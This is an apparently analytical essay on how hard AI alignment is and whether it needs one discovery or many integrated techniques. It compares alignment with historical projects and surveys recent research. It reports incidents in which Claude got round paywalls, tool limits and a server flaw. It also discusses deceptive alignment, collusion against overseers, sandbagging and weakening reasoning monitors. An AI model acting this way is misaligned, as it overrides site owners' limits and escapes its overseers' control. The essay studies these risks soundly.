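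In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 to look for such improvements. Each automated researcher worked on one of ten failures that public tests can already measure, including deception, flattery and obeying prompts designed to get round a model's rules. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and kept trying to improve the scores without making the model less capable.

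The best methods worked on a test that the automated researchers had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from did not help. This work resembles Mittasch's search for a catalyst, in which one good result was enough and failures wasted only time.

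This is consistent with the finding that training on scenarios like the test did not carry over, because the two experiments measured different degrees of generalization. Chen and colleagues asked whether, for example, a method against deception still reduced deception on another test and in long conversations. Kutasov and colleagues asked whether training against a few temptations made a model better behaved in general, which is much more to expect.

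If alignment were a list of measurable failures, these results would suggest that machines could soon work through much of it. Someone would still have to combine the ten remedies in one model and check that none of them undid another, which Lyons and colleagues found as important in weapons development as inventing the components. Chen and colleagues also chose failures that are easy to measure, and they contrast these with harder problems, such as supervising work that people cannot judge, where an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed.

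### Whether good behaviour spreads

A single discovery could solve alignment more easily if many behaviours depended on one underlying trait, such as a stable character, because improving the trait would improve them all. The advice experiment is encouraging because a model that learned to counsel people in conversation also behaved better when it was acting alone and its own existence was at stake.

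A shared trait could also be a common cause of failure, and one mistake in training could damage everything that depends on that trait. Dung and Mai describe experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which researchers trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code and the models began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Later work linked the effect to something like an evil character inside the model, which the model had picked up from its initial training text.

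Some evidence against a single underlying character comes from Anthropic. Jack Lindsey works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had also found a sign of this. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

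The two accounts are compatible, since a few methods could generalise widely while many do not. Kutasov and colleagues wrote about techniques that had worked surprisingly well, and tested them mainly on smaller and older models, while Lindsey was describing how such training usually turns out. Lindsey's view is the better guide to how well an untried method will generalise, though the advice experiment shows that poor generalisation is not inevitable.

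Lindsey also explains why his team no longer mainly aims to understand fully the mechanisms inside a model, a goal that, if achieved, might have been the most plausible candidate for one great idea in alignment. Over the past year the team has turned to work that could help within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour and investigating its causes. Part of the reason is that developers can often catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes down, and this safeguard is getting weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

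### Seven techniques and their shared weaknesses

To see how far alignment techniques share weaknesses, Dung and Mai chose seven techniques and seven conditions that could make a technique fail. They assessed each of the 49 combinations by argument, without running experiments.

They considered human feedback, which is the current standard, and AI feedback, in which an AI following written principles replaces the human judges. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and alters them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker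 AIs, trains a stronger AI on the result, and repeats.

The conditions are less familiar. A technique may be so expensive, or reduce performance so much, that developers refuse to use it. AI may become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps. Models may learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or several AIs may collude against the people overseeing them. Training on a narrow task may make a model misaligned more broadly, which is called emergent misalignment. Judging a piece of work may be no easier than doing it. A model may also generalise dangerously, behaving well in training and badly elsewhere. In the table, "yes" means the condition could defeat the technique, and a question mark means Dung and Mai were unsure.

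| Technique | High cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Work hard to judge | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
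| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three techniques that are easiest to adopt have nearly identical weaknesses in this table. Human feedback has five, and AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share all of them, so a company that used all three would still have those five weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering are a much better pair because they share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation, which affects every technique except Scientist AI.

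Even a partial overlap in the layers' weaknesses undermines layered defence, just as rare shared failures account for most of the risk from backup pumps at nuclear plants. A fourth layer with the same weakness as the first three would add very little.

This reasoning applies less neatly to high cost than to the other conditions. A cheap layer can make up for another layer's inability to detect deception, but it cannot make an expensive layer affordable, and each added layer raises the total cost. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might pay for approaches that companies racing one another would not.

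Even affordable layers may not work together. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering can all fit into the way companies now train models. Debate and iterated amplification are designed for models that acquire their abilities and good behaviour in the same process, whereas today's models acquire most of their abilities first. Dung and Mai's most promising pair would therefore need a good deal of integration before it could serve as a defence. They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change, much as Los Alamos kept a small group working on implosion.

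A "yes" in the table could mean anything from a remote possibility to a near certainty, so counting the "yes" entries gives only a rough idea of the risk. The analysis is also uncertain in places. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but the text describes it as potentially prone to both. Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety testing and other measures that apply after training, though they expect them to be useful, partly because such measures work so differently. They call their analysis exploratory.

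### One habit, four kinds of incident

Episodes outside the laboratory show how much can depend on one trait. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

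Claude was doing ordinary work such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as instructed.

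A single disposition seems to cause most of the items on an otherwise varied list. It is awkward to remove because people want an agent that keeps trying when something goes wrong. Anthropic's newer models had been getting perfect scores on the blackmail test, but a model that passes that test can still ignore a paywall.

Anthropic judged that the incidents did very little harm. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company's immediate response was to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. This response did not depend on changing the model's character. Anthropic also thought clearer instructions about what Claude could do, and where, might have prevented some of the failures. But people give AI systems ambiguous tasks every day, so the company combines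 alignment training with other safeguards, including classifiers (programs that detect unwanted behaviour).

Safeguards outside the model can also fail through one small fault. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfigured test environment gave models internet access that nobody knew they had.

### Present models, tested by their makers

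Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Anthropic knows its systems better than any outsider and has published embarrassing results, but it also chose what to test and report. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results, since the methods were developed around Anthropic's training process and constitution.

A perfect score is also easy to overrate. By the rule of three, a model that never misbehaved in 1,000 independent trials could still misbehave up to about three times in 1,000, and that limit applies only to situations like those in the trials. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so those models could not have been trained on descriptions of the test. Later models may have been, which makes their scores harder to interpret. Anthropic acknowledges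 that its audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own, and it regards the alignment of highly intelligent models as unsolved.

Nobody has tested any of these techniques on a system far beyond human ability. Chen and colleagues showed that their methods still worked on models 4.7 times larger, which is useful evidence for modest increases in size. But some problems appear only at scale. For example, the small reactor at Oak Ridge ran for ten months without the xenon problem that shut down the much larger one at Hanford within days.

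The closest available substitute is a weak-to-strong training experiment. Dung and Mai report that the stronger model outperformed its supervisor on some tasks but not all. The researchers could measure the difference only because they already knew the right answers, and with a system far more capable than they were, they often would not know them.

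## Arguments over which pattern AI alignment would follow

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted a chart that alignment researchers still use to compare how hard they think alignment is. Its scale runs from trivial through steam engine, Apollo, and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP is the open question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Olah thought that nobody knew where alignment belonged on the scale, and that researchers should therefore work through the levels one after another.

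### One scale for two kinds of difficulty

Olah's scale combines how much work a problem takes with whether it needs a new idea. Going from the steam engine to Apollo adds an enormous amount of work but little need for new science, since NASA started with most of the physics it needed. Going from Apollo to P versus NP adds a great need for new ideas but little work. The United States could speed up the Moon landing by hiring more people, but it could not count on settling P versus NP that way.

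Researchers who use the scale also interpret it differently. One commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay from late 2025, took the scale to measure hours of work, however people spend them. Another thought "steam engine" meant that today's methods of training and testing would keep working on far more capable systems. Two people could therefore agree that alignment is as hard as Apollo while one means a large budget and the other means a long list of unsolved technical problems.

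*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) tried to make the scale more precise. It defined difficulty as the complexity and effort needed for alignment, and gave each level a technique that would be enough at that level. Human feedback is enough at level 2. Levels 4 to 6 need AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, eventually with tools that look inside the systems being supervised. At level 7, researchers must experiment on dangerous systems while keeping them contained. Level 8 requires a theory of how models generalise, worked out in advance because experiments would come too late. Level 9 requires abandoning deep learning, the method behind current models.

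Martin's scale covers both patterns, although his definition mentions only complexity and effort. Up to level 7, the scale describes something like systems integration, because each level mostly adds a technique to the earlier ones. At levels 8 and 9, it describes a missing discovery.

### Hubinger's case for Apollo

Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that alignment could well be as hard as the Apollo program and that researchers have seen little evidence to rule this out. He doubts it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

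He considers most current models pretty well aligned. If developers only had to train away bad behaviour that they could easily detect, he would rate the difficulty of alignment as "trivial" or "steam engine" and expect them to succeed. But he worries that bad behaviour will stop being easy to detect. When a person can read a record of what a model did and judge it, developers can find a fault, change the training and check again. A system smarter than its overseers may do things too complex for them to follow, with faults too subtle for them to notice, and then they have no reliable way to tell whether a change helped.

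Hubinger also worries that models will behave well for the wrong reasons. In early 2024 he listed three ways training might produce a misaligned model and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic. The table compares those estimates with his view in late 2025.

| What might go wrong | Chance in 2024 | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to make a large model misaligned | 5–10% | Now 1–5% |
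| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Only the easy version has appeared |
| Training on long tasks in the world rewards seeking power | 20–25% | Hardly encountered, and still the most concerning |

The second danger comes from the many characters a model learns from its training text. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever ones score well. A weak model imitates a superintelligence badly, so training favours cruder characters, including the scheming robots of fiction, whose blackmail is easy to spot. A much more capable model might imitate a superintelligence well and hide its intentions.

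The third danger is that training a model on work such as running a company for years rewards it for gathering money and influence. A model with settled long-term aims would then have a reason to behave well during training, to keep developers from changing those aims. If it did, training would have no bad behaviour to correct.

A developer has to avoid all three dangers, just as every part of a series system has to work. If the dangers are independent, the newer figure for the first and the older figures for the other two give a 29% to 39% chance that at least one proves catastrophic. Hubinger did not combine the figures this way. The dangers probably share causes, which would lower the combined chance.

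Hubinger proposes nine lines of research, including interpretability, AI-assisted oversight, a science of generalisation, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. He expects that developers will eventually have to trust a training process whose results they cannot fully check, so they will need to test it thoroughly on model organisms first. This resembles NASA's reliance on ground tests for Apollo. But NASA mostly knew what it had to build, whereas several of Hubinger's proposals involve open scientific questions, such as how to train a model to report its own intentions honestly, so his plan depends on more undiscovered ideas than Apollo did.

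Adrià Garriga-Alonso, the researcher who had left AI safety work, disputed the case in a reply to Hubinger. He thinks models have absorbed a strong sense of human goodness from human writing, and that each aligned model can help align a successor only slightly smarter than itself. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, but thinks the gap between successive models is growing and that a misaligned model helping with safety research could align its successor to itself. Another researcher objected that whether the gap grows depends on how it is measured, because the length of tasks that models can finish grows exponentially while some combined benchmark scores rise linearly.

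Garriga-Alonso's plan is also a series system, made of successive handovers. If each handover has a 98% chance of working, the chance that ten in a row work is 0.98^10, or about 82%. People, as well as the previous model, would have to check each new model, or one early mistake could pass down the whole chain.

### The case for a missing insight

Richard Ngo thinks scientific problems are usually solved by compelling insights, and he derives a test for claimed breakthroughs from this. People who hear the central idea may doubt that it is true, but they should readily see that it would matter a great deal if it were. Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration easily passes this test.

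Ngo then applied the test to the leading ideas in alignment. Some researchers hoped to split hard tasks into pieces that people could judge. Ngo replied that people already do this whenever they evaluate anything, so the hard part is saying how to split the task. Others hoped that a system concerned only with the short term would have no reason to scheme. Ngo thought that a system must do some long-term thinking to act competently over long periods, and that nobody knows how to stop that thinking from being directed at a goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed that a machine unsure of what people want would let them correct it. Ngo disagreed with this too. He found no existing insight strong enough to support a solution that would keep working as systems became more capable.

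Ngo's explanation is that alignment is an adversarial problem. Machine learning researchers often try many small changes and keep those that improve a score. Ngo thinks that whatever pushes a system towards general intelligence also pushes it towards misalignment by default, so using the same method in alignment tends to produce proposals whose flaws nobody can see any more.

He allowed that alignment might be more like engineering if developers can scale up existing methods cautiously enough to produce aligned AI systems that solve the rest of the problem. According to him, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, strongly disagrees. Yudkowsky thinks the core problem is so hard that no plausible amount of ordinary engineering could prevent a catastrophe without major new insights.

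Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, illustrates what he thinks is missing with an example from neural networks. Each artificial neuron passes its input through a simple function. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and deep networks trained badly. The network learns by sending a correction backwards through its layers, and each layer multiplies the correction by the slope of its function. A sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so after ten layers, ignoring the other multipliers, the correction has shrunk to at most

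(1/4)^10 ≈ 0.000001.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces the sigmoid curve with max(x, 0), whose slope is 1 for any positive input, so the correction does not shrink there. ReLU is much simpler and works better, but researchers took decades to adopt it. Yudkowsky fears that alignment has equally simple and robust solutions that researchers would eventually find, but that developers will build the first dangerous systems before then, using the equivalent of sigmoids.

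The ReLU activation function is close to a pure single-discovery success, because it took a one-line code change and anyone could see within hours that training had improved. It spread so well partly because it was easy to test. An equally simple idea in alignment might already have been published without anyone being able to show that it works on a system smarter than its makers.

Yudkowsky thinks alignment would be possible even for human scientists if they had a hundred years. But in an August 2026 debate, recorded in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), he said that aligning superhuman systems was beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

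Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, thought Ngo's test was too strict. Shimi argued that Ngo had judged Charles Darwin and Einstein by their mature theories, but had judged Alan Turing's model of computation as it stood before Turing had proved much with it. Such people first relied on clumsy and partly wrong ideas that they later discarded. Galileo's ideas about motion on a moving Earth would have looked at the time like a change in the rules. He thought a researcher who pursued only compelling ideas would abandon the flawed ideas that lead to good ones.

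Ngo welcomed the objection but denied having compared mature theories with an unfinished one, pointing out that Darwin's insight also needed decades of further work. He mainly wanted people to distinguish an idea that might solve alignment from one that is merely the best available. Both positions can be right if the test is for judging claimed solutions and not for choosing what to work on.

Even a perfect test would not settle which pattern alignment would follow. Ngo's review suggests that no current idea is enough by itself. That could be because a great insight is missing, or because alignment needs many modest techniques working together and no great insight.

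### The case for integration

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, takes the second view. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that no "magic" insight will solve AI safety, and that it will need defence in depth and a great deal of work on infrastructure before and after companies release their systems.

Barak first compares AI safety with aviation. Commercial airlines now have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall a hundredfold, halving about every seven and a half years. Barak thinks AI safety is harder because developers do not have 50 years. They also cannot track one outcome, such as whether a plane landed safely, because a general AI system can go wrong in as many ways as people can.

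He also compares AI safety with computer security. Cryptographers knew by 1996 that MD5, a method for making a short fingerprint of a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020. Similarly, an AI that finds software flaws helps little unless companies already have a way to send patches that users' devices can verify.

These examples are good evidence that an insight can be insufficient, but weaker evidence that no insight is missing. Public-key cryptography is also part of computer security, and no amount of careful work on delivering keys by courier would have replaced it. Barak's own plan also depends on AI systems following detailed written rules as reliably as the stakes require, even when an attacker supplies some of their input, and he says researchers do not yet know how to achieve this.

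Barak's preference for detection over refusal shows how much the arrangement of safeguards matters. Suppose an attacker has to make 60 dangerous requests, with independent outcomes. If the model refuses 95% of the time and a single answer is enough to cause harm, the chance that it refuses all 60 is 0.95^60, or about 5%. A monitor that flags only 5% of dangerous requests has about a 95% chance of flagging at least one of the 60. Detection does better here because it has to succeed only once, like a parallel system, whereas refusal has to succeed every time, like a series system. This advantage depends on the attacker needing many requests and on the company responding before the harm is done.

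### Counting person-years

The Alignment Forum essay that compared early rocket theorists with NASA's workforce also tries to place alignment on Olah's scale by counting labour. It estimates that steam-engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and that rocketry took about 3.5 million up to the end of Apollo. Alignment had taken between 3,600 and 27,000 by early 2026.

The essay then looks at what each older field had achieved after the same amount of work. The table gives its low, middle and high estimates for alignment.

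| Person-years so far | Steam-engine safety | Rocketry |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | About 1870: safety valves and boiler inspections in use, thermodynamics unfinished | About 1945: V-2 missiles |
| 10,000 | 1880s: close to done | About 1950: American teams designing an improved V-2 |
| 27,000 | 1895 or later: almost or entirely done | About 1954: a new test missile, with human spaceflight still a distant hope |

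The essay's author thinks alignment is less finished than steam-engine safety was at a similar point, but further along than rocketry, and guesses that it is 10–20% done. Combined with the labour estimates, this guess implies that alignment would take 18,000 to 270,000 person-years in total. Most of that range is above the total for steam-engine safety, and all of it is well below the total for Apollo.

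These figures are weak. The author got most of them by asking AI models, whose estimates differed. ChatGPT's highest estimate for alignment was about twice Claude's, and the author could find no reason for the difference. The comparison is also uneven, because the steam-engine figure covers only safety work, while the rocketry figure covers everything.

Person-years are an even worse measure of progress if an idea is missing. The same essay estimates that mathematicians have put only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into P versus NP, less than its middle estimate for alignment and a tiny fraction of Apollo's total. If alignment resembles P versus NP, much of the work so far may have been preliminary exploration, and "10% done" would mean very little. The essay considers this unlikely because most safety work, with the exception of cryptography, adds layers of precautions and fixes faults one by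 one. But it allows that alignment may depend on a missing field of knowledge, as air safety depended on aerodynamics.

### Survival by any one of four routes

Alignment may also be just one of several ways to avoid disaster. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive AI, any one of which would be enough. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If neither happens, powerful systems might have goals that lead them to spare humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

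If the four routes were independent and each had an even chance of working, the chance that all of them failed would be 0.5^4, or about 6%. To bring that below one in a thousand, each route would need about an 82% chance of success. Cappelen and his co-authors therefore argue that anyone who sees no significant risk must be unreasonably confident about these routes, since each faces a serious challenge. For example, a ban needs the whole world to agree, but each country would gain by going ahead.

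The routes are probably not independent. A system that could deceive its developers about its goals might also escape detection later, so the same ability could defeat both alignment and oversight. Oversight also has to work every year, so although it is one layer in a parallel system, it is itself a series system over time. Cappelen and his co-authors consider a period of a few thousand years. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have only about a 14% chance of lasting two thousand years.

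If several routes could each prevent disaster on their own, alignment could fail safely as long as another route worked. This would make both a missing insight and a badly integrated set of techniques less dangerous, but it would not settle which pattern alignment itself would follow.

### What the proofs of 2026 changed

Olah used P versus NP to represent problems that need an idea money and effort cannot reliably produce. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved several problems of that kind, though P versus NP itself was still open in early December.

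On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than standard methods. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper almost unreadable without AI help. She said it was full of irrelevant citations and gaps in explanation, and that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human.

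On 23 November Anthropic, and later that day OpenAI, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. The theorem shows that the permanent has no similar shortcut using additions and multiplications. Anthropic proved that for a grid with n rows, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

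exp(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. A polynomial such as n^k equals exp(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k log n however large k is, so no polynomial number of steps is enough.

Aaronson thinks the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP look similar (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Both shorten the calculation in a very unusual way and then finish with diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, a research programme aimed directly at this question. The Unique Games proof seems to contain a new central idea, while the VP ≠ VNP proofs combine an old idea with new machinery. Two companies reached much the same argument within a day, an example of what Merton called a multiple discovery.

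In each case the developers could tell when they had succeeded. The proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. The mathematician Levent Alpöge produced a Lean proof of the generalised Riemann Hypothesis with Anthropic's models, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts its length at 17.4 million lines. Because a computer does the checking, nobody has to read them all, and an AI system can try many strange ideas and discard the ones that fail, much as Mittasch did with catalysts.

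This also bears on Ngo's test, for which he had pointed to Aaronson's list of signs that a claimed proof of P ≠ NP is wrong. One sign is the lack of a clear overview. The Unique Games paper would have looked suspicious by that standard, but it was right. Mathematicians needed clear explanations partly because they had no quicker way to catch mistakes. When a computer can check the answer, people can trust an insight without finding it compelling.

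Computer checking still depends on people to state the goal. Bill Gasarch, another complexity theorist, warned in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so the computer checks a proof of something else. People can manage this risk for most famous conjectures because the statements are short, even when the proofs are very long.

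### Whether alignment could have a checker

Nobody has a short statement of alignment that could be proved in Lean. Such a statement would have to define what developers and users intend, including in situations they have not thought of. It would also have to describe the AI system, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and enough of the world to determine which actions cause harm. A proof that a system follows a set of rules would be only as good as the rules. Barak, who wants such rules, notes that researchers cannot yet find and resolve all the contradictions and ambiguities in them.

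Without a proof, developers have to rely on tests, which a model may recognise, and on human judgement. The 2026 proofs illustrate the limits of that judgement. Experts could not follow the argument for the Unique Games Conjecture when it appeared, and could safely accept it only because of the Lean code. A plan for aligning a superhuman system might be just as hard to follow, with no equivalent of Lean to check it. The lack of a reliable check would also explain why AI systems have done well at reducing alignment failures that researchers can already measure, while the harder problems remain.

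Some researchers are trying to turn parts of alignment into problems whose solutions can be checked. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to use a model's internal workings to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically. Winer (2026) describes the steps ARC hopes to follow in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Researchers would monitor training to see what structure the model acquires, use that knowledge to predict the model's behaviour by calculation, and combine the prediction with a description of the situations the model will meet. They could then train the model to lower the estimated risk.

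If ARC succeeds, its method would deal with failures too rare for testing to find. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion successful tests. Winer hopes to estimate the rate without seeing any failures. ARC still needs much more general ways of making such estimates. It would also have to define catastrophic failure, and the estimate would leave out any danger the definition omitted, which is the same as Gasarch's problem.

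AI also makes the mathematics much cheaper. Clark (2026), another co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 478* that one researcher at Resolution used AI agents to write about 600,000 lines of Lean formalising a major theorem in geometry, which the organisation uses to study how models learn. The work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000. Clark thinks the boom in mathematics might help make AI safe. However, the computer checked only the proof of the theorem, not whether the theory correctly describes how large models learn.

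*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) makes a more direct case for optimism. Snider argues that superhuman research ability arrived before AI systems could act freely in the world, and that Claude is trustworthy enough to work alone for weeks. An AI that can navigate millions of lines of proof might also navigate the billions of features inside a model. On this view, an automated researcher could find whatever alignment lacks, whether that is one idea or a thousand repairs, and Ngo's exception would then apply.

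Anthropic has reported that Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, which makes Claude's trustworthiness less certain than Snider suggests. Snider also concedes that if Claude had called the Riemann hypothesis too hard, or steered Alpöge towards an easier problem, Alpöge probably would not have noticed. Lean can catch a false proof, but it can't detect that a researcher is holding back. This limitation would matter more in alignment research than it did in number theory, because a misaligned model might have a reason to hold back.

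Barak had also predicted that there would be no clear gap between the arrival of AIs that are expert researchers and the widespread use of AI agents in high-stakes work, so there might be little or no time to use the AI researchers first. One commenter asked Snider how doing research differs from acting freely in the world, since neither requires a robot.

Another commenter replied that an AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis would be good news only if there is an alignment solution for an automated researcher to find. It would be excellent news if robust alignment is about as hard as the hypothesis. But if alignment is much harder than P versus NP, or impossible, the same AI would speed up the development of more capable systems long before it solved alignment, if it ever did.

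## Where the comparison between history and alignment breaks down

The teams behind the atomic bomb and the Moon landings knew what would count as success and could test for it. They could calculate from established theory and divide the work into parts. They survived most of their failures, and the materials and machines they worked with could not try to deceive them. Comparing alignment with either project is less reliable where alignment lacks one of these advantages.

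*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) lists five differences between the wartime project and the effort to build advanced AI. Physicists had already done the hard science when the project began in 1942. The technical problem was narrow and well defined. Scientists fleeing Nazi Europe had brought an unusual share of the world's expertise to one country. The government spent $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 dollars. The people doing the work feared that Hitler would get a bomb first.

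Two of these differences have shrunk. *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates that Apollo cost about $200 billion in today's money, which is 40% of OpenAI's valuation in early 2026, so investors can find such sums. Fear has grown too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Transformer. But competition between AI companies mostly creates pressure to build more capable systems, whereas fear of a German bomb pushed everyone on the Manhattan Project towards its goal.

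Martin and Halina also exaggerate how complete the science was in 1942, since plutonium and the Hanford reactor both surprised the physicists. Even so, alignment researchers have nothing as reliable as the theory of the chain reaction.

The one similarity they accept is that making a technology work is only part of success. In 1945 a group of physicists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which predicted an arms race and urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon, but the government used it anyway. A technique that made AI systems follow their developers' intentions would work just as well for developers with bad intentions. Martin and Halina think AI has more in common with the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal while people argued over who should control it. That describes the spread of AI well, but engineers could learn from blackouts, and people may not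 get the chance to learn from the worst failures of AI.

### A finishing line

*Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (Friederich and Dung, 2026) argues that people who talk about "solving the alignment problem" often rely on five doubtful assumptions. They assume that alignment is binary, so that a system either has it or lacks it, and that it is a natural kind, a category that, like gold, exists however people classify things. They also assume that alignment is mainly a technical problem, that it is realistically achievable, and that researchers can state in measurable terms what would count as success.

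Apollo seemed to have a clear end point, because a crew had either landed and returned or had not. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that alignment can have one. People's values conflict and change over time, and AI systems may change them too. For example, people who spend years working with AI agents may come to accept agents acting with less supervision, and a system that would once have counted as misaligned would then count as aligned.

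People can set a threshold for success even when success varies by degree, as NASA did when it asked for a 0.999 chance that a crew would survive. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it, handling it, solving it completely and solving it forever. In his earlier notes of the same title, one condition for solving the problem is that people can get a significant part of the benefits of superintelligence from some superintelligent systems. This is demanding, but it does not require every system to be safe for all time.

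A single discovery is more likely to solve alignment if alignment is a single problem. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies three meanings of the term. Some researchers mean that a system reliably does the task it was given, others that it does not worsen harmful trends in society, and others that it does not pursue aims of its own that could end in a takeover.

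These goals can conflict. Training a model to make fewer false statements improves alignment in the sense of reliability. A researcher worried about a takeover might object that it also makes the model more competent, and that a more competent system with bad aims would be harder to control.

However, a project can succeed without being about a natural kind. Landing on the Moon is not one either, and NASA decided what it meant. There is also some evidence that alignment is not an arbitrary category, since models trained only to write insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated ways. A researcher who says that one idea could solve alignment still has to say which of the three problems it would solve.

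Several critics question the assumption that alignment is mainly a technical problem. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, argues that values strongly influence even the experimental work and that researchers manage this influence badly. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), asking both how to encode values and which values to encode is still not enough. Some failures arise because one party has information that others lack, or because a system serves some people and not others, and better training would not fix either.

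A commenter on *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* offers the natural defence that the question of whom a system should obey was never part of the technical problem. This is a legitimate way to divide the work, and the Manhattan Project's physicists worked under a similar division. But the commenter concedes that alignment in this narrow sense is "arguably useless", because it could leave the world with many powerful systems working for rival groups.

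Friederich and Dung also argue that the Manhattan Project framing may lead society to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible. This is plausible because a company that promises to solve a finite problem can treat every advance as a reason to continue. But the same framing can support the opposite policy. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop AI development until the alignment problem is solved. Either policy could follow because the framing seems to make the decision to proceed depend on a declaration that the problem is solved.

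### A theory to calculate from

Nobody can calculate how a large model will behave after a given course of training the way NASA's engineers could calculate how much propellant a lunar lander needed before anyone had built one. Großmann argues from results in computer science that nobody will ever have a general method for certifying that a system is aligned, so he rejects the assumption that alignment is achievable.

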